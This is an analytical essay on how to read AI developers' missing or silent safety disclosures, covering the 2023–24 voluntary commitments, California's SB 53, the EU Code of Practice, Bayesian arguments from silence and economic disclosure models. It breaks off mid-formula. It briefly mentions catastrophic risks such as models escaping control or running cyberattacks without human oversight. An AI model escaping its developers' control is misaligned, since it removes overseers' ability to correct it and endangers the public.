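# Interpreting silence and missing disclosures as evidence about AI safety commitments

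## What AI developers have promised to disclose, and to whom

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for severe risks and to tell others what they find. These risks include help with making biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Some of the promises are voluntary, and some now have the force of law. Researchers, journalists and campaigners check them mostly by reading what the companies publish, and often find that a document, chapter or answer they expected is missing. Any such absence is an omission, whatever its cause. Noncompliance is failure to do what a commitment or a law requires. The two overlap less than one might expect, largely because the companies have promised different things to different audiences.

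An early case shows how hard it is to tell why a company has not published what it promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a running list of the companies that did so, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version that seems to date from early 2025 lists seven signatories that had not yet published a policy, including the French developer Mistral AI. Mistral may not have done the work at all. It may have had rules that its staff followed but had not written them up for outsiders. It may have written a policy and withheld it for commercial or security reasons. Or it may have believed that the promise did not apply to it, since the Seoul text covers only "frontier" models, meaning those that match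 or exceed the most advanced ones.

METR's list doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but the wording of the promise helps a little. The Seoul text makes no exception for sensitive information in the promise to publish a policy, so withholding one for commercial reasons would have been hard to reconcile with it. The argument that Mistral built no frontier model is somewhat stronger, although the signatories did not expressly make publication conditional on having one. IBM and Samsung were borderline cases, because whether their documents were "missing" depends on what kind of document a reader thinks was required. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a policy on severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

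A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a given risk level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A framework covers all of a company's strongest models. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the developer's report on the capabilities, tests and safeguards of one model or a small family. A determination is the developer's stated conclusion on whether a model has reached a given risk level in its framework. If a system card contains many pages of test scores but no determination, readers know how the model performed but not what the company concluded or which safeguards its policy now requires.

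### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A developer can owe a duty to assess a risk, a duty to act on the result, a duty to publish it and a duty to report it to a government. People tend to call all of these "transparency" or "safety", but a developer can meet one without meeting the others. If a company runs every test in its framework and keeps the results on an internal server, it has met its duty to assess, and it has broken a promise only if it had also promised to publish. Another company might publish a candid system card showing that a model crosses a risk threshold, then release the model without the safeguards its framework prescribes. It has disclosed the risk properly but failed to act on it. A company that sends a full report to a regulator and nothing to the press may have met every duty it has.

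An omission from the public record is therefore direct evidence only that the company did not publish something. Concluding that the company skipped its tests, or ignored them, requires a further inference, and how strong it is depends on what duties the company had.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce a set of commitments. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, preserves the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments, and only the sixth includes a promise to publish reports on models.

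In the first commitment, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people probe them for dangerous behaviour, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems and self-replication. They also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures through the reports described in the sixth commitment. Those reports were due "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The companies promised to include their safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They had to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the text names no one other than the company to judge what is responsible. It also sets no deadline for publishing a report after a release.

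The text contains little on the other two duties. Its preamble states in general terms that companies must make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public, but it sets no risk threshold and requires no particular step after a bad test result. The companies agreed to join a forum through which they could share information on emerging dangers, but they did not agree to file anything with governments.

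Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which they illustrate with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out at the time (CNAS 2023) that a new model no more capable than GPT-4 would not be covered. It is unclear whether "current" means the frontier as of July 2023 or one that moves as new models are released. If the frontier moves, a company that releases a strong model slightly behind the leader does not have to report on it.

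Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the promise of public reports but changes the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. A release by a company behind the industry's leaders could therefore call for a report under the September text but not under the July text. In both versions, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. There is no agreement on whether later laws have met that condition, or for which companies.

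The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 go further. Sixteen companies signed them initially, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text is also available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to check whether a model had crossed them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The White House text contains no specific duty of this kind.

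Under Outcome 3 of the Seoul commitments, companies' approaches are to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". The main promise is in Paragraph VII, where signatories agree to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", except where this would increase the danger or expose commercially sensitive material "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". In Paragraph VIII, signatories promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks of models and the company's adherence to its framework. This promise has no exception, so a signatory has a weaker excuse for not disclosing whether outside experts tested its model than for withholding the details of a biological weapons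 test.

A company that relies on the exception in paragraph VII does not have to announce it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company withheld a result after careful thought or never produced one. Seoul signatories also affirmed, in a single phrase, the practice of publicly reporting capabilities and limitations, but they set no timetable for reporting on each model. The only firm date in the text, the French summit, applies to frameworks. Several groups have scored companies on the White House and Seoul promises, and the scores depend on how the graders interpreted what the text leaves unspecified.

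### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned parts of this voluntary practice into law. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting companies to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check.

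The statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statute is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control.

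A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and conspicuously publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The legislature left the content of the thresholds to the companies. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

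SB 53 requires a company to "comply with" its own framework, so any promise in the framework becomes a legal obligation. For example, SB 53 does not mention determinations, but if a company's framework says it will publish one for each major model, leaving one out may breach the statute. Two companies could therefore publish identical system cards and only one break the law, because their frameworks made different promises.

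The duty to publish results attaches to each release. Before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, every frontier developer must post a transparency report. The basic contents are modest:

- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date, its languages and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

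Large frontier developers must also include in their transparency reports summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the transparency report, so the lack of a document with that title does not by itself show that a developer has failed to comply.

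The timing rule gives developers leeway in two ways. A developer's framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is modified enough to need a new report, so the developer helps decide when the duty arises. Also, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore needs no public report, however capable it is.

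Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state legislature exempted both the summaries and the incident reports from the California Public Records Act. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Until then, the lack of a public record of an incident report doesn't indicate that the company failed to file one.

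SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban covers statements, so it is hard to apply to plain silence. It would apply more readily to a system card that misleads by leaving something out, though the statute has no express rule on partial disclosure.

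Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. An advocacy group that spots a missing section, as some say they have in OpenAI's 2026 system cards, can publicise it or complain to the Attorney General. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to post its basic report breaks the statute but does not face them.

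SB 53's rule on redactions is its most useful provision for interpreting gaps. A developer may redact documents it publishes under the law's disclosure provisions when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction in any published version of the document", as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under SB 53, unlike the Seoul commitments, a deliberate removal should normally leave a visible mark, so an unmarked gap in a required document is harder to excuse as confidentiality.

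A redaction will not necessarily be marked, however, because describing it can give away the secret. The statute also calls for summaries, which always leave things out, and the redaction rule does not clearly distinguish those omissions from redactions. A company that reports a biological risk assessment in one sentence can argue that it has summarised the assessment and redacted nothing, but a company that leaves out the assessment entirely cannot, unless its framework did not call for one.

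New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026), so a section missing from a 2026 system card does not breach it. Illinois had enacted its law by 22 October 2026, when the institute published its comparison.

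### The EU Code of Practice

European law requires AI developers to disclose far more to regulators than to the public. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, with additional ones for the most advanced models, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet those additional obligations, and companies choose whether to sign it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. It does not list Meta. Companies that don't sign must still meet any obligations the Act places on their models and show compliance by other means. The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and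 the Commission has had the power to enforce them, including by requesting information, since 2 August 2026, on the dates given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories to the Code must fully assess systemic risk at least before placing a model on the market, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must add mitigations and assess again. Once a model is on the market, they must also review at least every 12 months whether they are following their own framework, and record any failures to follow it and the reasons. Outsiders could use that record to answer most of their questions about broken promises, but the Code does not require signatories to publish it.

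The main document, the Model Report, contains the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, a description of its safety and security mitigations, any available reports by outside evaluators (within the limits of confidentiality), and an outline of how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The company sends it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market, and may redact it only if national security law requires that. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The company also sends the AI Office its framework, likewise unredacted, within five business days of confirming it. European confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives.

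Signatories promise the public much less. They will publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", with material removed to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information. Other parts of the Code also promise less to the public than to regulators. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, within two to 15 days depending on the harm. Under AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, they give technical documentation to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office when it asks.

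A signatory that has done everything the Code requires would therefore often have published nothing. Mistral AI, one of the companies without a published framework on METR's early list, could have filed a complete framework with the AI Office without outsiders knowing. That defence does not apply in California, where a large developer that releases a frontier model must publish the required summaries even if it has filed confidentially with the AI Office.

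### Types of omission

The most common complaints about AI developers concern five types of omission: unpublished documents, late documents, missing sections, unstated determinations, and unanswered questions. Until a late document is published, outsiders cannot tell whether it is late or will never appear.

Unanswered questions are the easiest kind of silence to read too much into. E-mails released by the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, show that in December 2024 a researcher asked Amazon's press office for a statement on its progress towards the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections. The White House text did not oblige any company to answer such a request. Even SB 53 only requires developers to provide a way to contact them and does not require them to reply.

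| Omission | White House and Seoul | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Breaks the White House promise to publish if the model is in scope; a missing framework breaks the Seoul promise | Breaches the duty to publish if the developer is covered and, for a transparency report, has deployed the model | Often no breach in public; failure to give the AI Office the report breaches the duty to report, out of outsiders' sight |
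| Late document | No deadline for model reports; Seoul frameworks were due by the French summit | Breaches the duty to publish if the report follows deployment, or a materially changed framework takes more than 30 days | Concerns the AI Office, which may allow 15 extra business days |
| Missing section | May break the promise to publish, unless the company can rely on an exception | Breaches the duty to publish if a required summary is absent and no lawful redaction explains it | Often no breach in public, since summaries may leave out sensitive matter |
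| Unstated determination | White House: no promise to state one. Seoul: arguably owed under paragraph VII, subject to its exception | May breach the duty to summarise results, or the duty to follow a framework that promises a determination | Often no breach in public; the AI Office must receive the company's case that the risk is acceptable |
| Unanswered question from an outsider | No duty | No duty to reply | No duty; requests from the AI Office are a separate matter |

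## When a missing statement counts as evidence

Suppose a company's safety framework requires it to assess whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the system card for its latest model gives no conclusion. The company may have skipped the assessment, or done it and left out the result. Probability theory can't settle which happened, but a reader can use it to work out how much the omission should change their mind.

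### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule takes the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) and multiplies them by one number to give the odds after it (the posterior odds):

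P(N | S) / P(C | S) = [P(N) / P(C)] × [P(S | N) / P(S | C)]

Here N stands for noncompliance, C for compliance and S for silence about the item. P(S | N) is the probability that a noncompliant developer would be silent, and P(S | C) is the probability that a compliant one would be. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable silence is from a noncompliant developer than from a compliant one.

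An omission is evidence of noncompliance exactly when it is more probable under noncompliance than under compliance, which means the likelihood ratio is above 1. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of noncompliance, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If companies that ran their tests are just as quiet as companies that skipped them, silence carries no information about whether a company ran its tests. People often overlook this and conclude that a quiet company probably skipped its tests, because a company that had skipped them would keep quiet.

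Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of silence and of a statement add up to 1. By the same rule, then, if a published determination would be evidence that the company did the assessment, its absence must be evidence, however slight, that the company did not.

### Weak searches and strong ones

This seems to contradict the familiar slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is the title of a note to doctors by two medical statisticians, Altman and Bland (1995). They objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. In one of their examples, a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins, the investigators enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation they reported suggested that they needed 1,800. A trial of that size had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result if a worthwhile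 difference existed. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

The likelihood ratio shows why that conclusion was unjustified. By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments also has about a 5% chance of producing a significant result by luck. The trial was therefore about 95% likely to find nothing whether or not the difference existed, so the ratio is about 1. A trial large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference would find nothing 10% of the time if the difference existed and about 95% of the time if it did not. A blank result from that trial would favour "no difference" by more than nine to one.

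The slogan holds for the first trial but not the second. It has been useful in medicine because so many trials resemble the first. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials without significant results, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober tested the slogan on a question about fossils, also using the likelihood ratio. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence that they don't. But that evidence may be very weak if such animals rarely fossilised or if nobody has dug much.

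Readers of system cards can also search too little. The legal philosopher Tuzet (2015) distinguishes not knowing whether there are footprints in the snow from knowing that there are none. Someone who has read only a news story about a system card doesn't know whether it contains a given determination. Neither does someone who searched the file for "biological" when the developer had put the determination in a table headed "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Only a reader who has gone through the card, its appendices and the other documents it refers to can report that the determination is missing.

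### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented. The frameworks of 100 developers require an assessment of biological risk. Twenty developers skipped it, so the prior probability of noncompliance is 20%. "Noncompliance" here means failure to do the assessment, whatever the developer published. A developer that skipped the assessment has a 90% chance of leaving the determination out of its system card and a 10% chance of publishing one without an assessment to support it. The table shows how much the evidence from a missing determination depends on how often developers that did the assessment also leave the determination out.

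| Compliant developers that are silent | Silent developers that skipped the assessment | Silent developers that did it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a silent developer skipped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18 | 12 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 18 | 64 | 1.125 | about 22% |

An omission triples the probability of noncompliance in the first row but barely changes it in the second, although noncompliant developers behave the same way in both. Which row applies depends on the base rate of omission, the share of comparable developers or releases that leave the item out. A reader cannot learn that rate by studying only the suspected company.

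### Oversight, confidentiality and the absence of a duty

A developer that did its assessment may say nothing about it because it forgot to, because it wanted to keep it confidential, or because it had no duty to publish a determination. P(S | C) combines these reasons, but outsiders can often tell them apart with a second piece of evidence.

Of the 30 silent developers in the first row of the table, 12 did the assessment. Suppose four of them forgot to publish the result, four withheld it as confidential and four had no duty to publish it. Someone then writes to all 30 and asks for the missing determination. Three of the four that forgot publish it within days, and one of the four without a duty does so as a courtesy. One of the 18 that skipped the assessment runs it in a hurry and publishes the result. Only one of the five developers that publish after the request had skipped the assessment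 (20%), compared with 17 of the 25 that don't (68%).

In these figures, publication after a follow-up question is far more informative than a refusal. Publication lowers the probability of noncompliance from 60% to 20%, while a refusal raises it only to 68%, because most developers with a confidentiality concern or no duty also refuse. An assurance that the work was done, without publication, should count for less, since a developer that had skipped the work could give one almost as easily.

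A marked redaction makes confidentiality a more likely explanation for a gap. Suppose the 30 developers have to mark their redactions, as SB 53 generally requires. Three of the four with a confidentiality concern mark the gap, and one of the 18 that skipped the assessment risks posting a false notice. The assessment was then skipped in one of the four marked cases and in 17 of the 26 unmarked ones, or about 65%, so the marking rule makes unmarked gaps a little more suspicious.

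### The conditions for an argument from silence

Historians face the same problem when an ancient author fails to mention something. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) examines the Victorian writer Walter Cassels's argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John. Papias's book is lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read it and does not report that Papias mentioned either gospel.

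Milstead judges such arguments using a method from Timothy McGrew's article "The Argument from Silence" (2014). McGrew asks three questions. If the event had happened, how likely is it that the author would have noticed it? If he noticed it, how likely is it that he would have recorded it? If he recorded it, how likely is it that the record would have survived and come to our attention? Multiplying the three probabilities gives the approximate probability that we would have a record if the event had happened. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%.

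For a system card, the event is the assessment, and McGrew's product roughly estimates the probability that a compliant developer would visibly report it. In the worked example, the 15% rate of silence corresponds to three probabilities of about 0.95 each, and the 80% rate to three of about 0.58 each. If each condition is only somewhat more likely than not to hold, most compliant developers would therefore look silent.

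The first condition, that the source would have known, usually holds because the people who write a system card work for the company that ran the tests. It is less likely to hold for work by others, such as an outside evaluation whose results arrive after the card is finished, or for a decision that senior managers make at the last minute.

The second condition, that the source had reason to speak, varies the most. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, which models such inferences with a network of conditional probabilities, traces many silences to a conflict between what a source wants its audience to believe and constraints on its speech, such as the need to be accurate. If a source would gain by saying something but doesn't say it, the source probably doesn't believe it. The paper's two studies suggest that people reason this way.

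A developer would usually like to tell the public that its model falls below a dangerous threshold, and in California it faces penalties for saying so falsely. If it says nothing, it may never have done the assessment. But it may also have done the assessment thoroughly and disliked the result, in which case it complied with the duty to assess and is deliberately withholding what it found. Given the developer's motive to share good news, its silence is therefore better evidence that it had no favorable result to report than that it skipped the assessment.

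Douglas Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) uses everyday conversations to show when reasoning from a lack of knowledge is reasonable, and cases such as the Salem witchcraft trials to show when it is not. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton considers such an argument acceptable when it also rests on positive knowledge of what would have happened if the claim were true. For system cards, a developer's earlier publications can supply that knowledge. If its last four cards each contained a determination on biological risk under the same heading, a reader has good reason to expect one in the fifth. If the developer has never published such a determination, the reader needs another reason to expect one, such as a promise in the developer's framework.

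The third condition is that the statement, if it existed, would have reached us. Historians may miss a statement because a manuscript was lost, while readers of system cards may miss one because it was in a revised file, a separate risk report or a footnote nobody noticed. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg titled a 2011 essay with the everyday version of this condition, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) explains that, on Goldberg's view, a person can rely on this thought only if their community contains informants who quickly discover and report facts of the relevant kind, and the reports reach that person.

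The thought fails for minor or specialised facts. Levy gives the example of a video claiming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, where scientists had said 2.5 to 4. A viewer could not dismiss the claim for lack of news coverage, because news outlets would not have reported so small a difference. A determination added to the appendix of a system card is similarly minor. Someone who follows AI news closely would probably hear if a model had broken out of a test environment, but has no reason to expect to hear about the appendix. They may feel equally sure that they would hear in both cases, since people can overestimate how well their sources cover a subject.

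Relying on intermediaries weakens an argument from silence further. Cassels had to assume that Papias would have noticed, recorded and transmitted the facts about the gospels, and that Eusebius would have done the same with what Papias wrote. Milstead therefore multiplies six probabilities. If all six are 0.95, the argument is about as strong as one with three probabilities of 0.9. If all six are 0.6, it has almost no force. If a newspaper article doesn't mention a determination and someone concludes that the developer didn't publish one, they are making the same kind of argument as Cassels.

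Unanswered questions often fail the second of these conditions, though readers tend to take silence after an accusation as assent. *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey 2018) challenges the standard account of silence and the duty to object, which treats conversation as a cooperative exchange. It argues that this account describes an ideal world and leaves out actual conditions, especially for marginalised people. A large AI company isn't marginalised, but its press office isn't in a cooperative conversation with its critics either, and its lawyers may prefer that it say nothing to anyone.

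Levy goes further in defence of silence, arguing that experts need not answer bad objections and that the public can assume they would have dealt with any good ones. That assumption depends on the experts being reliable, and a developer's critics dispute its reliability. Treating the developer's silence as a sign that the question was foolish would be as wrong as treating it as a confession.

Some arguments from silence are not about what is true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents examples that are persuasive even though, if their conclusions were false, we would not necessarily have found out. Tuzet identifies one such use in law, where presumptions and burdens of proof settle what a court should treat as true when the evidence doesn't. A regulator could likewise have a rule that treats an undocumented test as if it had not been run. An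 official could apply that rule without believing that the test never happened, so a reader should not take the ruling as evidence that it didn't.

### Three common errors

The first error is counting several omissions with one cause as independent evidence. Suppose a system card lacks determinations on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and that each omission alone has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of noncompliance. Multiplying the ratios gives 216, which raises a 20% prior probability of noncompliance to 98%. But multiplying them is valid only if the omissions are independent once we know whether the developer complied. They aren't independent if a single decision to publish a short card caused all three.

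*The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, a blog post about whether several early Christian writers' silence is evidence against the story of Jesus's empty tomb, sets out the correct procedure, which is to weigh each new silence given the ones already counted. Suppose that, once the first determination is missing, a noncompliant developer omits the second 95% of the time and a compliant one 90% of the time, and that the same rates apply to the third once the first two are missing. The two extra omissions then raise the probability of noncompliance from 60% to only about 63%.

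The same mistake occurs when critics repeat one another. Alexandra (2014), in a book review, recounts an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman in which Charles hears a claim from Andrew and then from Bob, who accepted it only because Andrew had said it. Bob gives Charles no further reason to believe the claim. Likewise, five newsletters that report a missing section after reading the same social media post count as one observation.

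Another error is to notice omissions only in the documents of developers one already dislikes. A critic who reads only one company's cards never learns the base rate of omission, and so cannot tell which row of the earlier table applies. Searching one company's card until something turns up missing also produces weak evidence. If a compliant developer omits each of 20 checklist items independently 10% of the time, its card has about an 88% chance of lacking at least one. Even if every noncompliant developer's card has a gap, finding one has a likelihood ratio below 1.14 in favor of noncompliance.

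Sober discusses observation selection effects, in which the way someone gathers observations shapes what they can find. A reader can reduce the effect by choosing which items to look for before opening any card, then checking every developer for the same ones.

People also treat a developer's failure to publish an assessment as proof that it never did one. In the first row of the worked example, where silence is quite strong evidence, 12 of the 30 silent developers had still done the assessment. In the second row, 64 of 82 had. This mistake leads to unfair complaints and also weakens legitimate ones. A critic who can show that a company broke a promise to publish has a sound case. If the critic instead accuses the company of skipping its tests, the company can respond with a dated test record, and the broken promise may be forgotten.

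### Whether the probabilities are only guesses

The best objection to this method is that nobody knows the probabilities. John Lange raised it against historians in 1966, in a passage that Milstead quotes. A historical event may be unique, leaving no similar cases from which to calculate how often an author would have mentioned it. Lange concluded that historians would have to keep relying on hunches. Someone who applies Bayes' rule to a system card might seem to be relying on hunches too, but expressing them as numbers.

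Milstead replies that a reasonable range can replace a precise figure. For example, he puts the chance that Papias would have noticed the gospels' standing at between 0.8 and 0.95. This approach works better for AI developers than for ancient bishops such as Papias. A developer that skipped an assessment can't honestly publish the result, so the probability that a noncompliant developer stays silent is high, perhaps between 0.7 and 1. Moving within that range changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of less than 1.5. Most of the uncertainty is in how often compliant developers stay silent. Outsiders can at least partly observe that rate, because companies release many models and anyone can count what the model cards leave out.

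If readers are confident only that compliant developers are silent 10% to 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is between 3.5 and 10. If they think the rate is 70% to 90%, the ratio is between about 0.8 and 1.4. These ranges are wide but do not overlap, so a reader can still tell substantial evidence from almost none. The final probability is harder to estimate. If the prior is anywhere from 10% to 30%, the posterior runs from 28% to 81% in the first case and from 8% to 38% in the second.

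The more common an omission is, the less it can raise a reader's suspicion, however noncompliant developers behave. By Bayes' rule, the probability of noncompliance given silence can't exceed the prior probability divided by the overall rate of silence. If 80% of comparable cards leave out an item, its absence can multiply the probability of noncompliance by at most 1.25, so a prior of 20% can rise to at most 25%. Every developer in an industry may be silent because they all skipped the test, and a reader may have other grounds for suspecting this, but the silence itself adds little to those grounds.

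Rare omissions are harder to interpret. If only 5% of cards leave out an item, its absence could multiply the probability that the developer skipped the work by up to 20, but it's also possible that all the developers who left it out did the work. The rate also depends on which releases are treated as comparable. An omission that is common across the industry may be unusual for a company that has always included the item before. The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds, because base rates can show that an omission is weak evidence but can't by themselves show that it is strong evidence.

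In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had no strong expectation of finding any, and that they are justified because the gap gives them a structure for investigating related hypotheses. A missing determination can serve the same purpose. A reader can check whether the framework requires one, whether earlier cards contained one and whether the developer has published it elsewhere, all without estimating a probability. The silence is a good reason to investigate, but a much weaker reason to accuse the developer of anything.

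## Models and laboratory tests of deliberate silence

A developer may leave out a test result by accident, or it may decide not to publish the result after seeing it. Economists have studied deliberate silence since the 1980s, mostly using the examples of sellers who know the quality of their products and managers who know what their companies are worth. Their models predict who will stay silent, which helps a reader estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. Deliberate silence is usually more informative than accidental silence, because a developer that chooses what to publish has little reason to hold back a result that makes it look good. A result left out by accident could as easily be good as bad.

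### The unravelling argument

In the simplest models, everyone except the worst-placed party ends up disclosing, because readers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty.

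The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose every developer tests its model for biological risk, and the results fall into five equally common grades, from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest). Each developer knows its grade and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie about it. Each wants readers to think its grade is as high as possible. Readers assume that a silent developer has the average grade of all silent developers.

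1. If nobody publishes, readers assume a grade of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 do better by publishing.
2. That leaves grades 1, 2 and 3 silent, with an average of 2. Developers with a 3 now do better by publishing.
3. The remaining average is 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish as well.
4. Only developers with a 1 are still silent, and readers know it. Silence no longer gains them anything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always show everything, so he will withhold data only if buyers then think at least as well of the product as the full data would justify. But buyers who reason correctly don't overestimate products on average, so their estimate of each product must match what the full data would justify. The salesman therefore gains nothing by hiding data. Milgrom calls the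 buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

A reader who applied this argument to system cards would treat a missing result as the worst possible result, and a vague result as the worst one its wording allows. If a card said only that a model was below the developer's highest risk threshold, the reader would assume that it was just below.

The argument holds only if publishing costs nothing, readers can check what the developer publishes, they know that the developer has a result, and they are sceptical enough to assume the worst when they don't see it. Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require disclosure. Where his assumptions hold, laws against lying are enough because sellers disclose everything voluntarily. California's SB 53 both bans lying and requires disclosure, which makes sense if the assumptions fail for AI.

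Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. If the salesman has ten test results and the buyer has time for three, the salesman shows the best three. The buyer should then assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. A system card that summarises many tests may work the same way. A result missing from the summary was probably less flattering than the published ones, but not necessarily alarming.

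### When publishing has a cost

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. The cost might be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the help it gives to competitors. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford University lecture, explains the model. A firm compares what readers will think of it if it publishes, minus the cost, with what they will think if it says nothing. The firm at the threshold T is indifferent between the two, so if the cost is c:

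T − c = average quality of firms at or below T

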